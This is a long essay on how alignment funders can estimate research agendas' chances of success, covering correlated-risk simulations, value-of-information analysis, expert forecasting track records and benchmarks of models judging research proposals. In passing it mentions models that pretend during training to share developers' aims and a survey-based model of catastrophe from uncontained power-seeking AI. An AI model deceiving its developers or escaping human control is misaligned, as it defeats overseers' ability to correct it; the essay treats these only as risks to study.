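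One study compared seven techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as sudden jumps in AI capabilities, models that pretend early in training to share their developers' aims, and tasks whose results are as hard to check as to produce. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shared almost all its weaknesses with two related techniques, training on feedback from another AI and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Debate and representation engineering, which reads and alters concepts inside a network, had more complementary weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could fail if models generalised from their training in dangerous ways.

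These are two researchers' judgements, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. They also judged whether techniques would keep an AI safe, which is a harder test than the lie detector's four gates. But a funder can still use their table in a simulation. Each draw can first sample which of the seven conditions hold, then lower the chances of every agenda that depends on those conditions being absent.

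In a study of drug development, *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects*, Conter and Ion (2025) counted 47,546 drugs aimed at 3,464 biological targets, an average of 13.7 per target. They found that a drug was more likely to win approval if other drugs with the same target had done well. If a target has nothing to do with the disease, all the drugs aimed at it will probably fail.

Choosing drugs at random avoided most of this problem. A single drug failed to win approval 79% of the time, while a random set of 20 produced no approvals less than 1% of the time, about what independence would predict (0.79²⁰ is 0.9%). When Conter and Ion instead filled a portfolio with all the drugs for one target before moving on to the next, the portfolio gave a worse return for its risk in every year they studied. Alignment funders have less room to diversify, because they can choose from about 70 agendas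 instead of thousands of targets, and many of those agendas make similar assumptions about how neural networks work.

### How to draw correlated inputs

The simplest way to make agendas succeed or fail together is to give them a shared difficulty variable. In each run, the computer draws one number M for the whole field and a separate number εᵢ for each agenda i, all from a standard normal distribution, and combines them:

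Zᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢ

Agenda i succeeds if Zᵢ is above 1.80, which a standard normal variable exceeds 3.6% of the time. Each agenda therefore keeps its 3.6% chance overall, but a high M makes all of them more likely to succeed. The correlation between any two Zs is ρ, so ρ = 0 makes the agendas independent. This model is a single-factor Gaussian copula.

| Assumption about the agendas | Chance that at least one of 63 succeeds | Agendas needed for a 90% chance |
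|---|---|---|
| Independent, 3.6% each | 90% | 63 |
| Copula with ρ = 0.2 | 68% | about 245 |
| Shared rate of either 7% or 0.2% | 55% | about 804 |

The method also works for the transition probabilities. The computer finds the percentile of each Z and takes the same percentile of that gate's beta distribution, so a good draw of M raises the probability at every gate. Correlating the gates of one agenda this way also raises the average product of their probabilities, for the same reason as the easy and hard worlds did earlier. A correlation of 0.5 between the lie detector's gates would raise its overall chance of success from 3.6% to roughly 6%.

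Lo and Siah, in *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects*, used a copula to simulate a fund that raises $575 million and buys 23 drugs for rare diseases before they enter human trials. Each run draws random costs and durations, moves drugs through the phases and sells the ones that get far enough. They ran their main simulation two million times with a correlation of 0.2, then tried other correlations.

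| Correlation between drugs | Average annual return | Chance that shareholders lose money | Chance of more than 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9% | 10.9% | 6.7% |
| 0.2 | 11.0% | 19.3% | 14.5% |
| 0.4 | 10.3% | 24.4% | 20.2% |

Correlation barely changed the average return, but it made very bad and very good results much more common. A funder who needs only one working method should worry about the bad results, because a second or third success in the same run is worth less to her than the first.

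The difficulty is choosing ρ. Lo and Siah found no historical estimates for drugs, so their 0.2 is an assumption, and *Financing repurposed drugs for rare diseases* uses the same value. *A Portfolio Approach to Accelerate Therapeutic Innovation in Ovarian Cancer* (2019) instead used the judgments of scientists and physicians, who chose a correlation of 10%, 25%, 75% or 90% for each pair among 25 projects. An alignment panel could do the same, though people probably have little intuition for the difference between a correlation of 25% and one of 75%. They might find it easier to say how much one agenda's failure would lower their estimate of another's chance of success.

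Murray and colleagues recommend modeling a known common cause, such as an attacker's skill, as its own variable, and using a copula to correlate variables only when the cause is unclear. The Center for Global Development's *COVID 19 Vaccine Predictions Tool Methodology* describes a simulation that sets the Phase 3 success rate by platform, the technology on which a vaccine is based. A funder could similarly draw one value per run for all the agendas based on reading a network's internal activity, and another for all those based on debate.

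Experts are another source of dependence, because someone who is optimistic about one gate tends to be optimistic about the next. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, each run picks one expert at random and draws every input from that person's distributions. This is the simulated version of multiplying each expert's answers across the gates before averaging across experts. The lie detector's funder could use this method for her divided panel if each member has given a distribution for every gate.

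### Finding the input that matters

Sensitivity analysis measures how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in the result. One simple method moves a single gate up and down by one standard deviation and leaves the others at their means. Another calculates how much of the variance would disappear, on average, if someone revealed that gate's true pass rate. For Gate 3, the other means multiply to 0.12 and the variance of the pass rate is 0.035, so the share is

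0.12² × 0.035/0.001621 ≈ 31%

| Gate | Overall chance, one standard deviation down and up | Share of variance | Value of knowing the pass rate, in person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Small model | 2.4% to 4.8% | 9% | 0.3 |
| 2. Near the frontier | 1.8% to 5.4% | 20% | 2.1 |
| 3. Attacks | 1.4% to 5.8% | 31% | 3.2 |
| 4. Adoption | 2.1% to 5.1% | 13% | 2.0 |

The shares add up to 73%, and the rest comes from combinations of gates. Gate 3 has the largest share because its pass rate is low but about as uncertain as the others in absolute terms, so its relative uncertainty is the highest. If the panelists have time to discuss only one gate further, they should choose this one. Murray and colleagues suggest using disagreement in a similar way, to find the inputs where experts' differences change the result most.

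### Putting a price on finding out

The last column of the table comes from a value of information analysis, which asks how much better the funder would choose if she knew more. She first has to say what success is worth. Suppose she would give up 400 person-years of other work for a detector that passes all four gates. The expected benefit of the agenda is 0.036 × 400 = 14.4 person-years. The expected effort, counting each later stage only if the agenda reaches it, is

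6 + 0.6 × 12 + 0.24 × 8 + 0.072 × 4 ≈ 15.4

The agenda loses one person-year on average, so she turns it down.

If she knew the pass rate p at Gate 3, her expected gain from funding the agenda would be 47.04p − 15.12 person-years. She would fund it only when p was above 32%, which happens in 41% of the draws. Averaging the gain over the draws, with zero for those in which she declines, gives 3.2 person-years. Without knowing p she would gain nothing, so she should spend at most 3.2 person-years to learn it.

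No real study would reveal the pass rate exactly, but she might pay three people to spend three months attacking a detector of the same kind built by another team. The detector has a 30% chance of surviving, which would raise her estimate for Gate 3 to 42% and the expected gain to 4.5 person-years. If it fails, she declines as before. The experiment is therefore worth 0.3 × 4.5, or about 1.3 person-years, and takes 0.75 person-years of work.

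Information is worth less when it is unlikely to change the decision. If success were worth 1,000 person-years, the agenda would be well worth pursuing on her current estimates, and learning the pass rate at Gate 3 would change her decision only in the worst cases. The value of learning it falls to 1.3 person-years, even though more is at stake. Learning the pass rate at Gate 1 is worth little in either case, because the first stage takes little work and she can soon use its result to decide whether to start the second.

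Health economists routinely do this kind of analysis with a mixture of counted and guessed inputs. Goranitis, Barton and colleagues (2016), in *Testing and Treating Women after Unsuccessful Conservative Treatments for Overactive Bladder*, compared strategies for choosing each woman's treatment. For one operation, they used published results to get a Beta(1050, 837) distribution. For treatments given after a wrong diagnosis, which few studies cover, they asked eight colleagues for the lowest, most likely and highest values, and one resulting distribution was Beta(4.32, 25.86). The same strategy came out best throughout their sensitivity analyses, but enough uncertainty remained that they called for more research. A funder comparing two agendas may likewise find one ahead in most draws even though neither has a precise estimate.

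Alignment funders also have no agreed figure for what a working method is worth. The assumed value of 400 person-years affects the answer as much as any pass rate does, so the funder should repeat the analysis with several values.

### Froolow's simulation of AI risk

In 2022 a health economist writing as Froolow used Monte Carlo on another chain of uncertain steps, the path from advanced AI to a permanent catastrophe caused by loss of human control. The steps came from a 2021 model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Froolow asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each of six steps, assuming that someone had built AGI and that the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying the average answers for the six steps gave a risk of 18.7%.

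Froolow then borrowed a technique from Sandberg and colleagues. They had collected published estimates of each factor in a standard formula for the number of civilisations in the galaxy, picked one estimate per factor at random, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The mean of the results was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100, but 30% were below one. Froolow did the same with the survey, picking one person's answer for each step and repeating this 5,000 times. More than half of the resulting risks were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or higher. The headline estimate fell to 1.6%.

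Most of that fall came from the choice of average. The 1.6% comes from averaging log-odds, and the ordinary mean of the same 5,000 results is 9.65%. Critics pointed out that the ordinary mean is the right figure for a decision, as it was for the funder's divided panel. If the chance of winning a game is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss is worth taking at the ordinary mean of 25%, but looks bad at the log-odds figure of 9%. The ordinary mean also needs no simulation, because with independent draws it is just the product of the ordinary averages for each question. (The 18.7% was higher because Froolow had averaged the log-odds for each question.)

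Another objection was that the method mixes different people's answers across the steps instead of first multiplying each person's own answers together. When Froolow kept each person's six answers together, the ordinary mean rose from 9.65% to about 17.3%, though the two figures aren't exactly comparable because some people had skipped questions. With both corrections, the estimate is almost back to 18.7%.

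The simulation was also sensitive to a few extreme answers. After Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

Froolow's main conclusion was that the world probably has either a low risk or a very high one, and that funders should pay to find out which. The step that best separated the low-risk draws from the high-risk ones was whether people could contain a power-seeking AI. This is a sensible use of sensitivity analysis, but it treats the spread of opinions as a spread of possible worlds. If everyone gave the same answer because they were equally ignorant, the method would show no uncertainty, even though research could still be very valuable.

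The simulation varied the six probabilities but always multiplied the same six steps. Critics objected, as they have to other models that multiply stages, that the outcome could come about in other ways. Froolow agreed that the analysis treated the model's structure as fixed, having found only one published model with numbers for each step. A version that merged some steps, leaving four, produced a somewhat smaller share of very low risk estimates but a similar overall pattern. That checks whether six steps are too many, but not whether the outcome could come about without them.

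The lie detector example shows how much the model's structure can matter. Varying the four pass rates independently left the average at 3.6%, but allowing for a detector to be adopted even after attackers had broken it nearly doubled the average, to about 7%. If the funder isn't sure that this second route exists, she can include it in each draw with the probability she gives it. At 50%, the average is 5.3%.

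She can do this only for routes she has thought of. For the rest, risk modellers can add a "leak", a small probability that the outcome happens in some way the model omits. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. A leak of 3% would raise the detector's chance of adoption from 3.6% to 6.5%. None of the four beta distributions would help the funder choose between a leak of 3% and a leak of zero.

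## How such judgements have done where outcomes are known

Most of the numbers in the lie detector's model, including the size of a leak, are judgements. Nobody can yet check such judgements against finished alignment agendas, but researchers in other fields have recorded what experts expected of a project and later compared it with the outcome.

Expert probability estimates can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. An expert is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 30% of the projects given a 30% chance succeed. An expert discriminates well by giving higher probabilities to projects that succeed than to projects that fail. Suppose 10 of 100 agendas will pass a gate. A forecaster who gives every agenda a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose between them. Another forecaster, who gives 60% to the ten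 that will pass and 50% to the other 90, ranks the agendas correctly but expects 51 to pass instead of 10.

A funder with money for only one agenda mainly needs discrimination. If she also has to decide whether any agenda is worth the money, she needs calibration too.

### Inventors' product ideas

Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, followed 559 product ideas that inventors had sent to the Canadian Innovation Centre between 1989 and 1993. For a fee, an analyst spent five to seven hours on each idea, rated it on 37 features, such as likely profitability and development risk, and chose a grade from A (recommended for development) to E (strongly advised to stop). The analysts then met as a group to agree on the final grade. A later telephone survey established which ideas had earned any sales revenue, and a second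 survey covered ideas from 1994 to 2001.

| Grade | Ideas, 1989–93 | Reached the market | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Reached the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |
| All | 559 | 11% | 465 | 9% |

In the first sample, the analysts' grades separated successes from failures well. In a random pair of one success and one failure, the success had the better grade 81% of the time, counting ties as half. Random grading would give 50%. The grades also predicted profit. Among ideas that reached the market, the median return was +26% for grades A and B, −13% for C and −29% for D.

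The analysts' grades predicted success less well in the later sample, though Åstebro and Koehler considered them accurate there too. If A to C count as predictions of success, the grades were right for 81% of the later ideas, up from 79% in the first sample, but calling every later idea a failure would have been right 91% of the time. The analysts had given a C or better to 45 of the 60 successes in the first sample, but they gave one to only 14 of the 40 in the second, where the chance that a success outranked a failure works out at 60%. By then they had almost stopped giving As and Es and gave 82% of the ideas a D, so the grades separated far fewer of them.

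Calibration is harder to assess because the analysts gave grades, not probabilities. Åstebro and Koehler fitted a statistical model that reproduced 90% of the analysts' choices, and treated the model's probability that an idea would get a C or better as the analysts' probability that it would succeed. By this measure, the analysts overpredicted success. Ideas with high probabilities succeeded much less often than forecast, and the probabilities were too spread out for an outcome so hard to predict. Of the 148 ideas with a C or better, 103 never sold.

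Åstebro and Koehler's explanation is neglect of base rates. An analyst studied the merits of one idea and compared it with a few similar ones from the files. The procedure did not prompt analysts to consider what share of all ideas reach the market, or how predictable success is. Judging ideas this way should make analysts too optimistic when success is rare and too confident when it is hard to predict. The analysts were more pessimistic about ideas with uncertain demand or development, but not pessimistic enough.

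The evidence for overprediction is weaker than the evidence for discrimination, though, because a C wasn't really a forecast of success. With a C, the centre advised the inventor to go ahead on a small scale and expect modest returns, which may be sound advice at a 20% chance of success. Before the centre saw figures on its own success rate, its senior analyst said it expected fewer than 10% of ideas to succeed commercially. This was close to the actual rate, so at least one person there had taken the base rate into account when asked about it directly.

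Åstebro and Koehler recommend tying each grade to a probability based on past outcomes. Applying the first sample's success rates to the grades in the second predicts about 33 successes, and there were 40. A table of past frequencies would therefore have kept the overall forecast reasonable, even though the analysts had become much worse at telling successes from failures.

Such studies can mislead when a forecast causes the outcome it predicts, as when an inventor gives up after receiving a D. Åstebro and a colleague estimated that this effect was small for the centre's advice. It could be large for alignment agendas, because a funder who gets a low estimate may refuse the money an agenda needs to succeed.

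### Replications of published findings

In Gate 1 of the lie-detector agenda, a second laboratory reruns the code. This resembles a replication, where one team repeats another's study to see if the result holds up. Michael Gordon and colleagues (2021) pooled four projects in which researchers had forecast whether 103 findings from the social and behavioural sciences would replicate. The forecasters answered surveys and traded on prediction markets, where the price of a bet serves as a probability.

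If a price above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right 73% of the time. The average survey answer correlated with the outcomes almost as well as the market price did (0.56 compared with 0.58), so a funder who wants this kind of forecast hardly needs to build a market. Calibration was again worse than discrimination, as the average price was a little over 60% while about half the findings replicated.

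Unlike a panel judging a new agenda, these forecasters could read a finished study with its statistics. That was an advantage because findings with weaker statistical evidence were less likely to replicate. By Gate 2 or 3, the lie detector's panel would have similar evidence in the margins by which the detector had passed the earlier tests.

### Energy costs, where experts have erred in both directions

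Experts are not always too optimistic, so a funder can't correct their forecasts by subtracting a fixed amount. Jing Meng and colleagues (2021) compared expert panels' cost forecasts for six energy technologies with those of simple statistical models that extend past cost trends, and checked both against the costs observed in 2019. The experts tended to give narrower ranges, which contained the observed cost less often than the models' ranges did, and their medians were further from it. Both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology, so these experts were too pessimistic.

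Forecasters in a tournament on existential risk made the opposite mistake, overestimating progress in two climate technologies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had predicted 32 times that amount, and the median specialist 60 times. Specialists were less accurate on both questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate on the tournament's short-run questions overall. A panel that is short of independent alignment researchers might therefore lose little accuracy by including a few people with good forecasting records.

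Meng's trend models also relied on long series of past costs, which a new alignment agenda doesn't have. The experts' ranges were too narrow, which is the more useful warning for a funder and fits the overconfidence that the Australian defence study found.

### Forecasts of AI progress and risk

In 2021, professional forecasters on the Hypermind platform predicted the best scores that AI systems would reach on four tests by June 2022.

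| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions on specialist subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Classifying images altered to mislead the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The first two results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. Progress fell short of the forecast only on the last test, which measures robustness, a part of safety research. The researcher whose group had created the contest found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that safety was lagging behind capability. But the shortfall is very weak evidence about forecasters, because it was a four-point miss over one year on a test for image classifiers.

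Forecasters did better on AI capabilities in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the predictions of 421 people, most of whom had some professional or academic experience in AI. Their median forecast for the end of the year was nearly exact on a set of open-ended machine-learning problems (1.1 against a result of 1.13, where 1 is the level of human experts) and on very hard mathematics (40% against 40.7%). It was 20 points too low on cybersecurity puzzles and far too low on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ($16 billion against $30.4 billion).

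The same survey included four questions about risk. Each asked whether OpenAI's rating of the danger from its own models would rise by one level in a particular area.

| Area | Median probability of a rise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | 40% | No answer |

The persuasion question has no answer because OpenAI removed the category from its framework in April 2025.

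The three forecasts with known outcomes gave an average probability of 52%, and all three events happened. Epoch AI thinks the forecasters mainly underestimated how much language models could help people without expertise to create biological threats. But three related questions about one company's ratings aren't enough to establish a bias. They also concern how dangerous models would become, whereas a funder wants to know whether a safety method will work. Anthropic's goal of finding jailbreaks is still the closest thing to a scored forecast on that question.

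### Picking the better of two AI research ideas

Some recent studies have tested discrimination on AI research itself. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model. The task was to read descriptions of both methods and say which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Each test pair included at least one method published after June 2024, when the training data for the language models in the study ended.

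For 45 of these pairs, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 specialists, five for each of five topics, one of which was alignment. They spent about nine minutes on each answer. The majority answer was right for 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. Even the most accurate specialists on each topic, chosen after the results were known, were right only 60% of the time.

With only 45 pairs, the panels' true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. But panels that could pick the winner 70% of the time would almost never get as few as 22 of the 45 right. The specialists also didn't agree with each other much. Their individual answers matched their panel's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five members answered at random.

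Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. The model was right on 29 of the 45 pairs (64.4%), seven more than the specialists. That lead could be luck, although the model was scored more strictly. It was given each pair in both orders, and an answer that changed with the order counted as wrong. Guessing at random each time would score 25% under that rule.

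The stronger result comes from the full test of 1,585 pairs, on which the fine-tuned model scored 77%. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even with the search tool, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about the same. GPT-4.1 scored 48% when trained on its own written reasoning instead of on outcomes alone. The skill therefore seems to have come from training on thousands of outcomes, not from reasoning better about each case. This is discouraging for alignment research, which has only a handful of outcomes to learn from.

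Wen and colleagues checked whether the fine-tuned model relied on superficial clues. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea made little difference to the model's accuracy. The model was slightly more likely to choose ideas with longer descriptions. Mathematical complexity often misled the specialists, who chose the more elaborate method in pairs where it had done worse.

The model was less accurate, at 63.6%, on 35 ideas that other researchers had implemented but never published. This result may be a better guide to the model's usefulness for a funder, because the proposals a funder receives have not been filtered for success, while every method in the main test had worked well enough for somebody to put it in a paper.

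A much smaller model can learn the same task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards and used most of them for training. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters picked the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A version that had to explain its choice scored 71.35%.

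The match with Wen's 77% is partly a coincidence, because this test was easier in at least two ways. Mule and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations of the scores on that leaderboard. Their training and test sets also covered the same years, so the main result is weaker evidence of foresight than a test on later ideas would be. To address this, they added a second test with newer papers from other areas, such as speech synthesis, and report that the skill carried over.

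The best models have overtaken people at a related skill, choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next, within a budget of 40 hours on an H100 chip. At least two experts also attempted each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempt with less than half the computation, an estimated 2.3-fold advantage (95% range 1.15 to 4.37).

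*TasteVal* tests judgement against results, which is more informative than testing it against opinions. But its model could correct itself after every experiment, while a forecaster of Gate 3 must give a probability before the attacks begin. Skill of this kind would do more to raise an agenda's chance of passing than to help anyone estimate that chance.

### Judging safety proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) applied pairwise comparison to safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for empirical projects, and ten safety researchers graded them from 1 to 5. The researchers worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their grades. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had graded one proposal at least two points above the other. A model gets a pair right if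 it picks the proposal that the researcher graded higher.

Nobody has carried out these projects to see which ones work, so *TASTE* measures agreement with experts rather than success. A model could agree with the experts on every pair and still predict success poorly if the experts are wrong.

How far the experts agree does say something about how often they can be right. Suppose each of two researchers picks the truly better proposal with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree with probability

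q² + (1 − q)²

Baig and colleagues found that researchers agreed on 53% of comparisons before any discussion, which corresponds to a q of 62%. If the researchers shared some mistakes, as people trained in the same small field probably do, q would be lower.

Discussion alone did not help. Afterwards, agreement across all judgements was 49%, measured against researchers who had not been in the same conversation. It reached 68% only for judgements that a researcher still held with strong confidence, which made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons. On the final 92 pairs, where the grades also had to differ by at least two points, estimated agreement was 77%. The lie detector's funder could ask panelists which estimates they hold with strong confidence and treat the rest as little better than the base rate.

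The best language model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preference for 60% of the pairs. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were close to chance, even though those two were among the best at the time on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little.

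Some of the models' errors have identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to a proposal for answering the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy on the 18 pairs written for the same prompt rose by 17 points. A funder who uses a simulated panel should therefore present competing agendas in both orders and leave out her description of what she hopes to fund.

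A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time or material for a considered opinion. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. The objection seems fair, and it also applies to Wen's nine-minute answers. The Canadian analysts spent hours on each idea and, at least in the first sample, discriminated much better, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that the extra time was the reason.

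*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far behind it in concrete methods and expected success. As in *TASTE*, a large part of the score depends on resemblance to people's choices, so a model could lose marks for finding a better direction than the field did.

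### From these tests to a gate

Most of the AI studies test whether a forecaster can pick the better of two similar ideas, but a gate has a fixed threshold. Two lie detectors might catch 40% and 60% of planted lies after three months of attacks. A forecaster could correctly pick the second as better, but both would fail Gate 3, which requires 80%. Pairwise accuracy of 77% therefore helps in choosing between agendas but doesn't provide a transition probability.

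To turn a ranking into a probability, the funder needs a base rate and an estimate of how much to adjust it for the expert's opinion. The Canadian data give an example of this adjustment. In the first sample, a grade of C or better multiplied an idea's odds of reaching the market by 3.6, and a D or E multiplied them by 0.32. In the second sample, the factors were closer to 1, at 2.4 and 0.76.

Suppose the base rate for Gate 3 is 30%.

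| If the panel discriminates like | Chance after a favourable opinion | Chance after an unfavourable opinion |
|---|---|---|
| the Canadian analysts, 1989–93 | 61% | 12% |
| the Canadian analysts, 1994–2001 | 51% | 25% |
| the specialists choosing between AI methods | 30% | 30% |

The last row treats the specialists' 48.9% as pure chance. It is unclear which row applies to a panel on lie detectors, and this matters more than most refinements to the panel's procedure. A funder who has no evidence about her panel might reasonably start near the middle row, since the first row is based on people who did one kind of assessment full-time for years.

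The other large difference is time. The product ideas that succeeded took about a year and a half to reach the market, and the AI forecasts for 2025 looked one year ahead. If every stage of the lie-detector agenda takes its full time, the Gate 3 result will arrive four and a half years after the start. By then, the models under test and the attackers' tools will have changed completely. Even over one year, the Hypermind forecasters missed the mathematics result by almost 38 points.

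The funder can shorten the forecasts by asking for new ones at each gate. Her first estimate for Gate 3 is a forecast four and a half years ahead, but once the detector has passed Gate 2, the panel needs to forecast only one year ahead and can use the Gate 2 results. She still needs the early estimate to decide whether to start, and she should give it a wider distribution than the later one.

Building a record of long-range forecasts also takes a long time. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned questions about AI progress with horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that 69 of the 111 questions had a clear answer by June 2023. Those questions covered a whole field, in which something measurable happens every month. A single alignment agenda has four gates, and if it fails the first, no one learns whether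 it would have passed the other three.

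## Testing whether an estimate adds information to its prior

The lie detector's funder has too few outcomes to tell yet whether her panel's 35% for Gate 3 reflects anything about this particular detector. A sceptic would say that the panelists arrived with general opinions about how often alignment research works, and that the ranges, discussion and beta distributions only restated those opinions with more apparent precision.

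Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) conceded this about very similar numbers in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, where they tried to work out how dangerous an AI model must be before its developer should have to add safeguards. For biological weapons, they divided an attack into six stages and multiplied the conditional probabilities, as a pipeline model does. Because there have been effectively no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times from which to estimate those probabilities, they called the stage numbers "structured expert priors rather than empirical posteriors" (a posterior is the distribution someone holds after using the evidence). More elicitation could refine the numbers and attach ranges to them, but no outcome could show that they were wrong. People can correct a bad estimate for cyberattacks, however, because breach reports and test ranges supply real frequencies.

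Alignment gates are somewhere in between. They have almost no history, but people do want to attempt them, so results will eventually arrive.

### The case against such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the most developed version of the sceptical argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They hold that a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter with past frequencies, a reliable theory, or a record of skill on similar questions, and they argue that forecasters of human extinction from AI have none of these.

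Most of this applies to alignment gates too. Estimates for the lie detector ranged from 1% to 43% depending on the reference class, no theory predicts which detectors will survive attacks, and nobody has a record of forecasting such gates.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point to a months-long 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risk. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Few people changed their minds, even though the organisers paid them to persuade one another. If forecasters hardly respond to evidence and argument, their estimates probably reflect what they believed before the tournament.

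Even a track record would help little with very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who also knows them but never goes below 1%. They calculate that if the two forecasters predict different sets of events, the first would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of the higher score, under a scoring rule based on the logarithm of the stated probability. Having both forecast the same events would cut this to roughly a hundred thousand, which is still impractical. The problem is milder for the lie detector's gates, which have probabilities between 0.3 and 0.6, but it affects the overall 3.6%.

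Their conclusion is narrower than their argument. They object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of such numbers, but accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers. They also think forecasting AI milestones is worthwhile, because forecasters can build a track record on them. A foundation spending its own money doesn't have to justify a probability to every reasonable citizen, but it still needs that probability to be reliable.

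### Why refusing to give a number doesn't help

The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. In the earlier example, the lie-detector agenda had an expected effort of 15.4 person-years, and success was worth 400 person-years. If the funder backs it, she is acting as if its chance of success were at least 3.9%, whether or not she writes that down. Writing it down lets a colleague ask which gate she is optimistic about and lets someone check her estimate against the outcome later.

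Distrust of forecasts doesn't favour inaction either. A commenter under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, the two writers can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would increase it. Similarly, a funder who rejects an agenda because its estimate is unreliable is still judging that it would probably fail.

Another commenter noted that a forecast of catastrophe has no clear baseline. The probability depends on how hard people will try to prevent it, and companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. A well-written gate mostly avoids this problem because it states the budget and the time, which makes the forecast conditional on the funder paying.

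These replies show that the funder can't avoid having a probability, but not that a panel can give her a better one than the base rate alone. To find out whether it can, she needs evidence about the panel.

### Comparing estimates before and after the evidence file

If the panelists' estimates only reflect what they believed on arrival, reading the evidence file shouldn't change those estimates. The funder can check this by asking for estimates twice, first when the panelists know only the wording of Gate 3 and that the detector has passed the earlier gates, and again after they have read the file. Suppose one panelist spreads 20 chips, each representing 5% of the probability, over the possible pass rates.

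| Pass rate at Gate 3 | Chips before the file | Chips after the file |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 4 | 8 |
| 20–40% | 4 | 8 |
| 40–60% | 4 | 2 |
| 60–80% | 4 | 1 |
| 80–100% | 4 | 1 |

Relative entropy measures how far the second distribution has moved from the first. It is the same formula that Cooke's scores use, here with logarithms to base 2 so that the answer is in bits:

Σ after × log₂(after/before) = 2 × 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 − 2 × 0.05 × 2 = 0.5 bits

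The answer would be zero if the file had changed nothing, and 2.3 bits if it had made the panelist certain that one of the five ranges was right. Comparing whole distributions is better than comparing averages, because a panelist who moves from a vague 50% to a confident 50% has learned something from the file even though the average hasn't changed.

A panelist can move far from the prior without having learned anything true. To check, the funder could give half the panel a file with a worse Gate 2 result, explain the change afterwards, and discard those estimates. If both versions move the panelists equally, the panelists are reacting to reading a file rather than to its contents.

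She can also check whether the estimates tend to move in one direction across many agendas. A panelist who expects the file to raise an estimate should already have given a higher one, so the average estimate across 20 agendas should barely change. If it rises by 15 points, either the panelists were too pessimistic at first or the files are one-sided, perhaps because the teams wrote them.

### Asking a second panel

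A panel might respond sensibly to its file and still give an answer that another panel wouldn't. Grant agencies have studied this more than alignment funders have. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes a study at the Finnish Academy in which two expert panels reviewed the same proposals. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.23, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging the outside reviewers' scores from before the discussions gave the same kappa, so the discussions had not made the outcome more consistent.

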